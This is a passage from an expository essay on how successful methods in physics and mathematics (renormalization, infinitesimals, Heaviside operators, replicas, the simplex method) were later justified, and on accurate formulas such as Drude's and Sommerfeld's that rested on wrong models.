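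Coarse-graining made it possible to calculate the critical exponents. Near the fixed point, each step that rescales length by a factor l multiplies a small deviation by l^y. The exponents follow from the values of y, which depend only on the coarse-graining map. In his 1971 papers, Wilson used an approximate map to calculate exponents for the three-dimensional Ising model.

Wilson and Michael Fisher then treated the number of dimensions as a variable, 4 − ε. Above four dimensions, mean-field theory is correct because fluctuations do not change the exponents. Just below four, β is approximately 1/2 − ε/6. Setting ε = 1 for three dimensions gives 1/3. The close agreement is partly luck, since the approximation is reliable only for small ε. However, Vitaly Ginzburg had already worked out in 1960 that mean-field theory should fail below four dimensions, and Wegner says this agreement about four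 dimensions convinced him that Wilson was right.

Very little of the mathematics was new. Since the 1950s, particle physicists had been studying how the strength of a force changes with distance, and fixed points were familiar from the theory of dynamical systems. *Theories of Matter* explains that physicists had always used a set of couplings to calculate averages, whereas Wilson's new idea was to use it to calculate another set of couplings.

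### A coarse-graining step by hand

In the 1970s, Alexander Migdal and Kadanoff devised a much cruder map that keeps only the coupling K. *Renormalization group flow and fixed-point in tensor network representations* (Ueda, 2024) derives it for the two-dimensional Ising model. The aim is to double the grid spacing by keeping every second spin in every second row.

1. Some of the unwanted spins lie at the centres of the new, larger squares. Remove their links and add them to the parallel links along the edges of the squares. Each remaining link now has strength 2K, and the central spins no longer affect anything. This is the approximation.
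2. Each remaining unwanted spin, σ₂, lies between two spins that we want to keep, σ₁ and σ₃. Add up its two possible values:

   e^(2K(σ₁ + σ₃)) + e^(−2K(σ₁ + σ₃)) = 2 cosh(2K(σ₁ + σ₃))

   This is 2 cosh 4K if σ₁ and σ₃ are equal, and 2 if they are opposite.
3. A direct link of strength K′ between σ₁ and σ₃ would give A × e^(K′) if they are equal and A × e^(−K′) if they are opposite, where A is a constant. Matching the two cases and dividing one by the other gives e^(2K′) = cosh 4K, or

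K′ = ½ ln cosh 4K

If K is 0.3047, K′ is 0.3047 as well, so this is a fixed point. Starting slightly to either side of it gives very different results:

| Steps | Starting below | Starting above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 0.292 | 0.320 |
| 4 | 0.269 | 0.348 |
| 6 | 0.211 | 0.437 |
| 8 | 0.096 | 0.745 |

In the first case, the coupling shrinks towards zero, so distant spins are independent and the magnet has no magnetisation. In the second, the coupling grows without limit and the spins line up. The critical point is the boundary between the two cases.

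ν depends on the slope of the map at the fixed point, which is 2 tanh 4K = 1.68. Each step doubles the spacing, so 2^y = 1.68, which gives y = 0.747 and ν = 1/y = 1.34.

The map correctly gives a critical point, with a disordered phase on one side and an ordered phase on the other. It also gives the correct result for Ising's line of spins. In one dimension there are no links to move, so the rule becomes K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K, which is exact. K′ is always smaller than K, so the line never becomes a magnet.

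The map's estimates are poor. The exact critical coupling is 0.441, so the map puts the critical temperature 45 percent too high. Its ν of 1.34 is about a third above the exact value of 1. That gives an α of about −0.68, which would keep the heat capacity finite at T_c, but Onsager showed that it becomes infinite. Mean-field theory does worse, with a critical coupling of 0.25 and a ν of 0.5.

In two dimensions, if we enlarge the spacing by a tiny factor at each step instead of doubling it, this approximation gives exactly the right critical coupling, but ν is still 1.33. That is closer to the reverse of what *Continued functions and critical exponents* (2023) suggests, which is that the approximation may misplace the critical point but leaves ν unaffected. *Real Space Renormalization in Statistical Mechanics* (Efrati, Wang and colleagues, 2013) points out that physicists can rarely carry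 out a coarse-graining step exactly, so they want approximations that improve with more work. Newer tensor-based methods have an adjustable level of detail for this purpose, although the improvement is slow.

### Why the details drop out

A map with only one coupling cannot show what happens to the others. In Wilson's full space of couplings, each step multiplies suitable combinations of couplings by a factor l^y, with a different y for each combination. Physicists call a combination relevant if it grows (positive y) and irrelevant if it shrinks (negative y).

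In a three-dimensional fluid or Ising magnet, only two relevant combinations of couplings matter here. They correspond to t and h, so an experimenter reaches the critical point by adjusting temperature and pressure for a fluid, or temperature and magnetic field for a magnet. Everything else that distinguishes xenon from a magnet is in the irrelevant combinations. The slowest of these to shrink has y ≈ −0.83. After ten doublings of the grid spacing, it has fallen to 0.3 percent of its original size, while t has grown by a factor of about 60,000. The two materials start at different points in the space of couplings but end up near the same fixed point, so they have the same exponents.

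Physicists call this universality, and the materials that share a fixed point form a universality class. The class depends mainly on the number of dimensions, the symmetry of the quantity that vanishes at T_c, and whether the forces are short-range. Superfluid helium, for example, is in the same class as magnets whose spins can point in any direction in a plane, and its exponents differ from those of an ordinary fluid. Researchers have since borrowed the word "universality" for other resemblances, such as similar representations in different neural networks.

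Large-scale measurements therefore reveal very little about small-scale laws. *Theories of Matter* notes that a coarse-graining step discards information, so nobody can reverse it to recover the original couplings. For example, someone could know a fluid's critical exponents to six digits without knowing what its molecules are like.

Wilson's theory also explains where universality fails. If the forces have a long enough range, mean-field theory is accurate, as it is for traditional superconductors except extremely close to T_c. A few systems have a marginal combination, with y = 0, which neither grows nor shrinks. In the eight-vertex model, which Rodney Baxter solved exactly in 1971, such a combination makes the exponents change continuously with the strength of one interaction, so they are not universal.

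The theory does well on the other tests too. It derives the exponents from the dimension, the symmetry and the range of the forces, without adjusting any of these to fit the exponents. It also implies that materials in the same class share certain ratios, such as the ratio between the constants in the power laws above and below T_c. Knowing β alone would not have suggested this. The theory does not give T_c itself, which depends on the details that drop out.

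### Current values and missing proofs

The most precise exponents for three dimensions come from the conformal bootstrap, which Duminil-Copin lists among the breakthroughs in the model's history. This method assumes that the critical point has an extra symmetry, under all transformations that preserve angles, and rules out exponents that would make the correlations between spins inconsistent.

| Exponent | Mean-field theory | Two dimensions (exact) | Three dimensions |
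|---|---|---|---|
| β (density gap or magnetisation) | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.3264 |
| ν (correlation length) | 1/2 | 1 | 0.6300 |
| γ (susceptibility) | 1 | 7/4 | 1.2371 |
| α (heat capacity) | 0 (a jump) | 0 (a logarithm) | 0.1101 |

Guggenheim's value of one third was therefore about 2 percent too high. Like Balmer's formula, this simple fraction fitted the measurements of its time but turned out not to be exact.

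None of the values in the last column comes from an exact solution. Ising and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had solved the three-dimensional model. Wilson's method also still lacks a full mathematical foundation. Arz explains in *Pathology-Free Real-Space Renormalization Group Theory on an Inverse Limit Space* (2026) that mathematicians have proved a number of the method's predictions, but usually by other means.

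One obstacle is that the map from old couplings to new ones does not always exist. Aernout van Enter, Roberto Fernández and Alan Sokal proved that in some cases, including the ordinary Ising model at low enough temperatures, a coarse-graining step leads to probabilities that no reasonable set of couplings can produce. These failures occur mostly well below T_c, so they may not affect critical points, but nobody has shown in general that the map exists there.

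Arz proposes to avoid the problem by using a sequence of larger and larger finite grids. On a finite grid, any set of nonzero probabilities corresponds to exactly one energy function, apart from an added constant, so a single step always works. But each step leads to a smaller grid, and a fixed point requires a space that the map sends into itself. Arz constructs such a space. As of September 2026, it was not known whether this space contains the kind of fixed point that Wilson's explanation requires.

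## What justified methods that already worked?

Wilson's coarse-graining gives the right exponents, although mathematicians have not shown in general that each step is possible. Many other methods also gave right answers long before anyone proved when they work.

### Infinitesimals

To find the slope of the curve y = x², early users of calculus let x grow by a tiny amount o. Then y grows by (x + o)² − x², which is 2xo + o². Dividing by o gives 2x + o, and dropping the o gives 2x, the right answer.

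In *The Analyst* (1734), the philosopher George Berkeley pointed out that o cannot be zero in the first step, which divides by it, but has to be zero in the second. He called such quantities "the ghosts of departed quantities". He did not dispute the answers, and suggested that they were right because two errors cancelled each other. Newton had tried to avoid the problem by using limits, but he had no exact definition of a limit.

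Augustin-Louis Cauchy made limits the basis of calculus in 1821, and Karl Weierstrass later gave the definition that mathematicians still use. The slope is 2x if, for every margin of error ε, there is a δ such that 2x + o is within ε of 2x whenever o is smaller than δ but not zero. Here δ = ε works, and o never has to be zero.

Careful definitions also showed where the old reasoning failed. In 1821 Cauchy thought he had proved that every convergent infinite sum of continuous functions is continuous. Five years later Niels Henrik Abel noted that sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − … converges everywhere but jumps at x = π. Cauchy's argument needs the sum to converge at a similar rate for all x, but this one converges more and more slowly as x approaches π.

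Mathematicians stopped using infinitesimals in proofs, though physicists and engineers kept calculating with them. In the early 1960s Abraham Robinson used mathematical logic to construct a number system that contains both the real numbers and infinitesimals, and in which the ordinary rules of algebra still hold. The slope is then the real number closest to 2x + o. This rounds off the o instead of setting it to zero, which avoids Berkeley's contradiction. Limits had been enough to justify calculus, but Robinson's work showed that mathematicians had not needed to give up infinitesimals.

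### Heaviside's operators

In the 1880s and 1890s Oliver Heaviside, a self-taught English engineer, solved the equations of telegraph circuits by treating differentiation as a number. He wrote p for "the rate of change with time", so that 1/p means adding up from time zero. Take the equation y′ + y = 1, with y = 0 at the start:

1. Write it as (p + 1)y = 1, and divide to get y = 1/(p + 1) acting on 1.
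2. Expand the fraction as 1/p − 1/p² + 1/p³ − …
3. Integrating 1 once gives t, twice gives t²/2 and three times gives t³/6.
4. So y = t − t²/2 + t³/6 − …, which is 1 − e^(−t).

This answer is correct, but ordinary algebra also allows the expansion 1 − p + p² − … in step 2. The rate of change of a constant is zero, so that expansion gives y = 1, which satisfies the equation but not the starting condition. Heaviside chose between such expansions by experience and by checking the results. He replied to critics that he would not refuse his dinner because he did not fully understand digestion. The Royal Society published two parts of his work on operators in 1893 but rejected the third.

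Thomas Bromwich gave a justification in 1916 using complex integrals, and engineers later adopted a simpler version based on the Laplace transform,

Y(p) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−pt) y(t) dt

Here p really is a number. The transform of y′ is pY − y(0) and the transform of 1 is 1/p, so the equation becomes (p + 1)Y = 1/p. When p is greater than 1, we can expand the solution as

Y = 1/p² − 1/p³ + 1/p⁴ − …

These are the transforms of t, t²/2, t³/6 and so on, which is why Heaviside's series worked. The other expansion converges only when p is between −1 and 1. Its first term, 1/p, is the transform of y = 1, the value y approaches over time. Its other terms are not the transforms of any ordinary functions.

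The Laplace transform does not exist for functions that grow as fast as e^(t²), but Heaviside's rules work for them too. Around 1950 the Polish mathematician Jan Mikusiński justified the rules without this restriction by going back to operators. He defined each operator as a fraction of two functions, much as an ordinary fraction is made from two whole numbers.

### The delta function

Heaviside often needed to describe a voltage that someone switches on suddenly. The step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at time zero, does this, but its rate of change is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is infinite. In the late 1920s Paul Dirac made this spike a standard tool of quantum mechanics. His delta function δ(x) is zero except at x = 0 and has an area of 1 under it, so that for any continuous function f

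∫ δ(x) f(x) dx = f(0)

No function can do this. If a function is zero everywhere except at one point, the area under it is zero, whatever its value at that point. Dirac knew this and called δ an "improper function".

Sergei Sobolev in the 1930s and Laurent Schwartz in the 1940s solved the problem by defining such an object through its effect on test functions instead of its value at each point. Test functions are smooth functions φ that vanish outside a bounded interval. An ordinary function g turns φ into the number ∫gφ, and δ turns φ into φ(0). Schwartz called anything that turns test functions into numbers in this way (with some conditions) a distribution.

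Distributions always have derivatives. If g is an ordinary smooth function, integration by parts gives

∫ g′φ = −∫ gφ′

because φ is zero far away. The right-hand side makes sense even if g has a jump, so Schwartz used it to define g′. For the step function it equals −∫₀^∞ φ′(x) dx, which is φ(0). The derivative of the step is therefore δ, as Heaviside and Dirac had assumed.

The theory also sets limits on how δ can be used. In 1954 Schwartz proved that no way of multiplying distributions keeps all the usual rules of algebra and calculus, so an expression like δ² has no standard meaning. The theory is also general enough that Bernard Malgrange and Leon Ehrenpreis soon used it to prove that every linear differential equation with constant coefficients has a solution for a source concentrated at one point.

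### Zero copies of a magnet

A spin glass is a disordered magnet, for example a non-magnetic metal with a few magnetic atoms scattered through it. Some pairs of spins favour pointing the same way and others favour pointing in opposite ways, so no arrangement suits every pair. David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick introduced a simplified version in 1975. According to *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024* (2024), they believed that it would be easier to analyse than more realistic models. Each of N spins interacts with every other spin, and the energy is

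H = −(1/√N) × the sum of g_ij σ_i σ_j over all pairs

where each strength g_ij is a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation 1.

Let Z be the sum of e^(−βH) over all arrangements, where β is one divided by the temperature. To find the magnet's energy and entropy, one needs the average of ln Z over the random strengths. This is hard to calculate, but the averages of Z², Z³ and so on are much easier. The replica method uses an identity that Chatterjee (2026), in *Michel Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses*, sets out:

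average of ln Z = the limit of (average of Zⁿ − 1)/n as n → 0

It holds because Zⁿ is e^(n ln Z), which is about 1 + n ln Z when n is small. The method then proceeds as follows:

1. For a whole number n, treat Zⁿ as the sum for n copies, or replicas, of the magnet with the same strengths.
2. Average over the strengths. The copies were independent before, but now the result depends on the overlap between each pair of them, which is the average of σ_i σ_i′ over all the spins. Identical copies have an overlap of 1, and unrelated ones have an overlap near 0.
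3. Guess the pattern of overlaps that dominates when N is large.
4. Treat the resulting formula as if n could be any number, and let n go to zero.

The identity is sound, but step 4 is not. Adding sin(πn) to the average of Zⁿ changes nothing when n is a whole number, but it adds π to the limit. The whole-number values alone therefore can't determine the answer. The number of pairs of copies, n(n − 1)/2, is also negative when n is between 0 and 1.

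Sherrington and Kirkpatrick guessed that all pairs have the same overlap q. This guess works at high temperatures, but near absolute zero it gives a negative entropy. Entropy is the logarithm of the number of available arrangements, so a negative value would mean fewer than one arrangement. In 1978 Jairo de Almeida and David Thouless found the temperatures and magnetic fields at which their solution becomes unstable.

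In 1979 Giorgio Parisi proposed a different pattern. He divided the copies into blocks and gave copies in the same block a larger overlap than copies in different blocks. He could then divide the blocks into smaller blocks, and so on. Block sizes are whole numbers at first, but they turn into fractions between 0 and 1 as n goes to zero. The results at absolute zero improved quickly:

| Levels of division | Energy per spin | Entropy per spin |
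|---|---|---|
| 0 (Sherrington and Kirkpatrick) | −0.798 | −0.16 |
| 1 | −0.765 | −0.01 |
| 2 | −0.764 | −0.004 |
| Unlimited | −0.763 | 0 |

Computer simulations gave an energy of about −0.76. In 1980 Parisi worked out the case of unlimited division, in which a function q(x) replaces the single number q. He later found that this function describes how often two arrangements drawn at random from the same magnet have a given overlap. Mathematicians were still sceptical. *An informal introduction to the Parisi formula* (2024) suggests that this was partly because Parisi's formula takes a minimum over possible distributions of overlaps, whereas the usual theory would suggest a maximum.

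Francesco Guerra found an argument that avoids zero copies altogether. Its simplest form applies to Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's solution. Weaken all the interactions by a factor √t, and put each spin in its own random magnetic field, of strength √(q(1 − t)). At t = 0 the spins are independent and the calculation is easy. At t = 1 the fields are gone and the original magnet is back. If F(t) is the average of ln Z divided by N, then for large N

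F′(t) = (β²/4) × [(1 − q)² − the average of (R − q)²]

where R is the overlap of two arrangements drawn from the same magnet. A square cannot be negative, so leaving out the last term gives an upper limit on F(1). This limit is Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's formula. It is exact only if R is nearly always close to q, so the argument also explains why their solution fails at low temperatures, where R varies.

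In *Broken Replica Symmetry Bounds in the Mean Field Spin Glass Model* (2003), Guerra used a more elaborate mixture to show that Parisi's formula is also an upper limit. Michel Talagrand then proved that the difference between the limit and the true value vanishes for large N. His proof appeared in 2006, 27 years after Parisi's first paper. *A note on the Guerra and Talagrand theorems* says that the proof's technical details somewhat obscure its elegance. A second proof, which covers more kinds of interaction, followed from Dmitry Panchenko's work on the hierarchy of overlaps, according to *A Constructive Proof of the Spherical Parisi Formula* (2023).

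These proofs confirm Parisi's answer but do not justify letting the number of copies go to zero. Nobody has a general rule for when that step is safe, so physicists who use the replica method on a new problem still need to check the result another way. The proofs also do not cover magnets in which only neighbouring spins interact, which Chatterjee describes as far less understood.

### The simplex method

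Linear programming means maximizing a quantity, such as profit, that is a sum of variables multiplied by fixed numbers, subject to limits on other such sums. The allowed combinations form a region with flat sides, and if there is a best value, it occurs at a corner. In 1947 George Dantzig introduced the simplex method, which starts at one corner and repeatedly moves to a better one along an edge chosen by a "pivot rule", until no neighbouring corner is better.

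It is easy to prove that the corner where the simplex method stops is the best one, but why it gets there so quickly is a puzzle. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) notes that in practice the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem.

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems that take far longer. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, discuss a version that is easy to check by hand. With three variables, the task is to maximise x₃ subject to

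- 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1
- ¼x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 − ¼x₁
- ¼x₂ ≤ x₃ ≤ 1 − ¼x₂

This region is a slightly squashed cube. Start at the corner where all three variables are zero, and always switch the first variable in the list whose switch from one limit to the other increases x₃:

| Corner | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/16 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 3/4 |
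| 6 | 1 | 3/4 | 13/16 |
| 7 | 1 | 1/4 | 15/16 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rule visits all eight corners, although a single edge joins the first to the last. With d variables it visits 2^d corners, so for 50 variables a computer making a million moves a second would need about 36 years. Other pivot rules avoid this long path, but researchers have found similarly bad examples for almost all of the major ones.

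In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Karl Heinz Borgwardt, Stephen Smale and others proved that the simplex method is fast on average for random problems. But real problems, such as scheduling an airline or running a refinery, have structure that random problems lack.

### Smoothed analysis

Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, combined the two approaches. Someone chooses the worst problem they can find, and then small random errors with standard deviation σ change all the numbers in its constraints. If T(x) is the running time on problem x, and g stands for the random errors, the three measures are:

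- worst case: the maximum of T(x) over all x
- average case: the average of T(x) over random x
- smoothed: the maximum over all x of the average of T(x + σg)

A later paper, also called *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, compares the third measure to finding the highest peak in a graph of the running times after blurring it, which mostly removes tall but very narrow peaks.

Spielman and Teng proved that the smoothed running time is at most a polynomial in the number of variables d, the number of constraints n and 1/σ. They used a pivot rule that follows the edge of the region's shadow on a plane. The shadow is a polygon, so the number of steps is at most its number of corners. If the path turns by at least an angle θ at each corner, there can be at most 2π/θ corners. Random errors make very flat corners unlikely, so the polygon usually has few corners. Most of the proof is devoted to showing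 that very flat corners are unlikely among those the method visits.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound was n⁸⁶d⁵⁵/σ³⁰. For 10 variables, 100 constraints and σ = 0.01, this is 10²⁸⁷, although the region has at most about 1.7 × 10¹³ corners. The theorem showed that the number of steps does not grow exponentially, but its bound was far too large to predict the actual number.

In *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Smoothed Complexity of the Simplex Method*, Huiberts, Lee and Zhang (2022) later reduced the bound's dependence on the noise to 1/σ^(3/2), and in 2025 Bach and Huiberts reduced it to 1/σ^(1/2). Making the noise a hundred times smaller now multiplies the bound by 10, rather than the original 10⁶⁰. The main improvement was to make one of the two directions that define the plane random, instead of relying on the noise to keep the plane from lining up badly with the region. In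 the example above, the new bound gives about 100,000 steps, again ignoring constants.

They also proved that no pivot rule can improve the dependence on the noise level σ, apart from logarithmic factors. The result is limited to that dependence, although Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way To Optimize* (2025) reports that the leading approach "can't get any better". The proof's examples also use (4/σ)^d constraints, or about 10²⁶ when there are d = 10 variables and σ = 0.01.

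### What real solvers do

It is less clear that smoothed analysis explains the speed of the simplex method on real problems. Bach and colleagues give several reasons for doubt:

- In most real problems, fewer than 0.1 percent of the numbers in the constraints are nonzero. Random errors make all of them nonzero. If the errors affect only the numbers that were nonzero already, Klee and Minty's example still takes exponentially many steps under some rules.
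- The theorems give better guarantees when there is more noise, but software manuals advise users to enter their data as precisely as possible.
- Real data can't always tolerate independent errors. In a standard test problem called PILOT4, random changes of 0.1 percent to the coefficients of one constraint make the original solution violate it by 150 percent on average.

They therefore started from the software, reading the code or manuals of four solvers, talking to developers and measuring standard test problems. They found that every major solver deliberately adds tiny random amounts to the limits in the constraints before or during the calculation, and accepts answers that violate a constraint by up to about 10⁻⁶. They then proved that a simplex method with these features takes polynomially many steps on average, provided the problem is sensibly scaled.

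This is a better explanation by the four tests. Its main assumptions come from observation, and the quantities in its bound can be measured. It also accounts for why larger perturbations tend to work better, which developers had noticed but could not explain. Making the perturbation a hundred times larger reduces the bound on the number of steps to about a tenth. But the analysis assumes exact arithmetic and the shadow rule, and most solvers use other rules. The bound also contains a factor of more than 1,000 for typical tolerances, so the roughly linear growth observed in practice is still unexplained.

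A result from November 2026 makes the perturbations look even more important. Warren Hirsch conjectured in the 1950s that n − d steps are always enough to get from any corner to any other. Francisco Santos disproved this in 2010, but his example exceeded the limit by only about 5 percent, so some polynomial limit still seemed possible. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that OpenAI has disproved this weaker conjecture too. For any polynomial limit, some region has two corners whose shortest connecting path exceeds it, so no pivot rule can guarantee a polynomial number of steps if the method visits only exact corners.

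In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts concludes that perturbing the limits provably speeds up Dantzig's method. She also notes that the smallest region OpenAI constructed has about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, so the disproof itself matters little in practice. On the same day, OpenAI published an algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in n and d, however long the numbers are. The algorithm settled a famous problem but doesn't explain why Dantzig's method is fast.

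### A new question about a known procedure

The simplex method is more like a neural network than Kepler's planets or Balmer's hydrogen are, because people designed it and anyone could print out every step of a calculation. Theorists had correctly worked out how long it takes on the worst problem and on a random one, but not on the kinds of problems people actually solve. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, described Spielman's attitude in Communications of the ACM as "I want to understand linear programming. What's the right way to do it?" Theorists had lacked a suitable definition of "usually fast", though the resulting proof also used a good deal of hard probability and geometry.

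Worst-case theory is just as misleading about training neural networks. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that finding weights that fit a set of examples is NP-complete even for a network of three simple neurons. A method that did this quickly for every set of examples could be used to solve thousands of other problems quickly, including many that seem hard. Yet engineers routinely train networks with billions of weights. To explain this, theorists will probably have to identify what is special about real data or about the way people train networks, as they did for the simplex method. Some engineering tricks that theorists leave out may be essential.

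The simplex method differs from network training in two ways. When it stops, a short calculation proves that its answer is the best one, but training gives no such guarantee. The person who writes a linear program also decides what each variable means, such as the number of barrels of oil to refine on Tuesday, whereas nobody assigns meanings to a network's weights. Even a complete theory of why training succeeds might therefore not explain what a particular trained network computes.

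## When did an accurate formula mislead?

Berkeley thought that calculus gave right answers because two errors cancelled. Mathematicians later used limits to show that calculus doesn't depend on cancelling errors, but some formulas in physics have been accurate because errors happened to cancel. An accurate formula can mislead people into accepting a false explanation of it, or into searching for the cause of a pattern that has none.

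### Metals as a gas of electrons

Metals that conduct electricity well also conduct heat well. In 1853 Gustav Wiedemann and Rudolph Franz found that, at a given temperature, the ratio of the two conductivities is nearly the same for different metals. About twenty years later Ludvig Lorenz showed that the ratio is proportional to the absolute temperature T. If κ is the thermal conductivity and σ the electrical one, then

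κ/(σT) = L

where L is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. Pizzochero (2025), in *Two Wrongs Make One Right*, gives a range at 0 °C from 2.12 × 10⁻⁸ for sodium to 2.90 × 10⁻⁸ for niobium.

Paul Drude offered an explanation in 1900, three years after the discovery of the electron. He treated the electrons in a metal as a gas of tiny particles that fly about freely and now and then hit a fixed ion. Suppose that there are n electrons in a unit of volume, each with mass m and charge e, and that the average time between collisions is τ. Then:

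1. An electric field speeds up each electron between collisions, which gives σ = ne²τ/m.
2. Electrons also carry heat from the hot end to the cold end, which gives κ = ⅓v²τc. Here v is their typical speed and c is their heat capacity, the heat they absorb per degree.
3. Dividing κ by σ gives mv²c/(3ne²), so the unknown τ drops out.
4. In an ordinary gas, mv² = 3kT and c = (3/2)nk, where k is Boltzmann's constant.
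5. Therefore L = (3/2)(k/e)² = 1.1 × 10⁻⁸.

Drude's result is the same for every metal at every temperature, as the law requires, and it contains only k and e, which physicists had measured in other ways. Calculated correctly, it is less than half the measured value. But Drude mistakenly doubled it in his original calculation, getting 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, which made the agreement look closer than it was.

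Steps 1 to 3 are still useful, but step 4 is badly wrong. In 1928 Arnold Sommerfeld applied quantum mechanics to the same gas. No more than two electrons can share a state, so they fill the available states from the bottom up to a high energy ε, typically a few electronvolts. At room temperature ε is about 200 times kT. The electrons that matter are therefore much faster than Drude thought. On the other hand, most electrons cannot absorb any heat, because the states just above them are full. For a metal with ε = 5 electronvolts at room temperature, the two theories compare as follows:

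| | Drude | Sommerfeld | Drude's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| v² | 3kT/m | 2ε/m | about 130 times too small |
| c | (3/2)nk | (π²/2)nk × kT/ε | about 60 times too large |
| L | (3/2)(k/e)² | (π²/3)(k/e)² | 2.2 times too small |

Sommerfeld's L is 2.44 × 10⁻⁸, very close to the measured values. Drude also had the wrong quantity changing with temperature. In his theory v² grows with T and c stays fixed, while in Sommerfeld's c grows with T and v² stays fixed, and this error cancels too.

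If Drude had used the true speed of the electrons but kept his value for their heat capacity, his L would have been about a hundred times too large. Pizzochero uses this to attack a common argument in philosophy that a theory's success would be a strange coincidence unless the theory were at least roughly true. J. J. C. Smart and Hilary Putnam, who made the argument famous, both used electrons as an example.

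Pizzochero calls the cancellation purely accidental, which goes a little too far. In Sommerfeld's theory, v² is proportional to ε and the share of electrons that can absorb heat is proportional to kT/ε, so ε cancels from their product whatever its value. Drude's gas behaves as if ε were about equal to kT. Although Drude was wrong about nearly everything else to do with the electrons, he was also right that the same ones carry both charge and heat, which is why n, m and τ disappear from the ratio.

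Physicists had evidence of this well before 1928. Each atom in a solid contributes about 3k to its heat capacity at room temperature, whether or not the solid is a metal. If every atom of a metal also released one free electron, Drude's theory would add (3/2)k per atom, so metals should absorb about 50% more heat than insulators, but they absorb about the same amount. Drude's account passed the first of the four tests and came close on the second, but it failed badly on this further prediction.

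### The Sommerfeld puzzle

Twelve years before he corrected Drude, Sommerfeld had produced a stranger success of his own. Bohr's theory could not explain the fine splitting of hydrogen's red line. In 1916 Sommerfeld combined Bohr's approach with Einstein's special relativity. Barley and colleagues go through the derivation:

1. Relativity changes the relation between an electron's speed and its energy. As a result, its orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so the electron has to go slightly more than once around the nucleus to get from one closest point to the next.
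2. Sommerfeld allowed only orbits that satisfy two conditions. The angular momentum must be kh/2π, with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. A similar quantity for the motion towards and away from the nucleus must be a whole number, nᵣ, times h.
3. Together these give the electron's energy, including its rest energy mc²:

E = mc²/√(1 + α²/(nᵣ + √(k² − α²))²)

Here α is the fine-structure constant, e²/ħc, or about 1/137. With n = nᵣ + k, the formula is very nearly Bohr's energy multiplied by

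1 + (α²/n²) × (n/k − ¾)

For n = 2, the orbits with k = 1 and k = 2 have slightly different energies, so the spectral lines from transitions to them are about 0.16 Å apart. No part of the formula was fitted to this splitting.

The model behind Sommerfeld's formula was wrong. Electrons do not follow ellipses, and physicists now attribute the splitting partly to the electron's spin, which nobody proposed until 1925. Yet when Charles Galton Darwin and Walter Gordon solved Dirac's equation for hydrogen in 1928, they got exactly the same formula. Only the meaning of k had changed; it is now j + ½, where j measures the electron's total angular momentum, including its spin.

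Ralph Kronig called this "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics". Schrödinger also thought it was luck, with good reason. His own relativistic equation, which leaves out spin, has l + ½ in place of k, where l = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For n = 2, the values of n/k are 2 and 1, which differ by 1. With l + ½ they are 4 and 4/3, which differ by 8/3, so replacing orbits with waves made the prediction 8/3 times the correct value.

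Adding spin corrects this by raising or lowering l + ½ by another ½, which gives l + 1 or l, a whole number again. Stefan Keppeler worked this out rigorously in 2003 and concluded that Sommerfeld's two omissions, waves and spin, accidentally cancel. On this view, the case resembles Drude's.

The philosopher Peter Vickers once thought the same, but changed his mind in 2020. He relied on work by Lawrence Biedenharn, who compared Sommerfeld's and Dirac's derivations mathematically and found that they share much of their structure. Vickers argues that Sommerfeld's theory had all the structure needed to derive the energies, and that spin, which it lacked, makes no difference to this formula. Heisenberg had already wondered whether the symmetries of the problem explained why the two derivations agree.

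*The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" and Its Extensions* (Suslov, 2024) gives a partial answer. Sommerfeld's kind of quantum condition is normally only an approximation to a wave equation, but Suslov shows that, with a standard correction, it gives the exact energies for a family of problems, including the hydrogen atom, vibrating springs and a simple model of a two-atom molecule. Because these problems have different symmetries, he agrees with Schrödinger that the match is a mathematical coincidence.

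But an agreement that recurs throughout a family and follows from a theorem is hardly a fluke. Suslov's theorem explains why an approximate method could give exact energies. It does not explain why Sommerfeld could ignore spin, because for relativistic hydrogen it starts from Dirac's equation, which already includes spin. His being able to ignore spin still depends on the two halves cancelling. Both sides therefore seem partly right, but neither explanation would have given Sommerfeld a way to know in 1916 which parts of his model to trust.

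Other predictions of the model were less successful. By the rule physicists then used, k had to change by exactly 1 when an atom emitted light, which gives the red line three components. Dirac's theory gives the same energy levels but five components. In a January 1926 letter that Barley and colleagues quote, Bohr wrote that he could not say whether it had been good or bad luck that the planetary orbits fitted hydrogen so well. He thought the fit had tempted physicists to apply ordinary mechanics too crudely but had also helped them towards quantum mechanics.

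### The Titius–Bode rule

Sommerfeld's formula was right even though his model was wrong. With the distances of the planets, the formula itself was the problem. In 1766 Johann Titius added a paragraph to a book he was translating, in which he pointed out a pattern in these distances. If the Earth's distance from the Sun is 1 astronomical unit (AU), the pattern is

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × N

where N is 0 for Mercury, 1 for Venus, and then doubles for each planet. Johann Bode made it popular from 1772.

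| Body | N | Rule (AU) | Actual (AU) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0 | 0.4 | 0.39 | +3% |
| Venus | 1 | 0.7 | 0.72 | −3% |
| Earth | 2 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Mars | 4 | 1.6 | 1.52 | +5% |
| Ceres (found 1801) | 8 | 2.8 | 2.77 | +1% |
| Jupiter | 16 | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0 |
| Saturn | 32 | 10.0 | 9.58 | +4% |
| Uranus (found 1781) | 64 | 19.6 | 19.2 | +2% |
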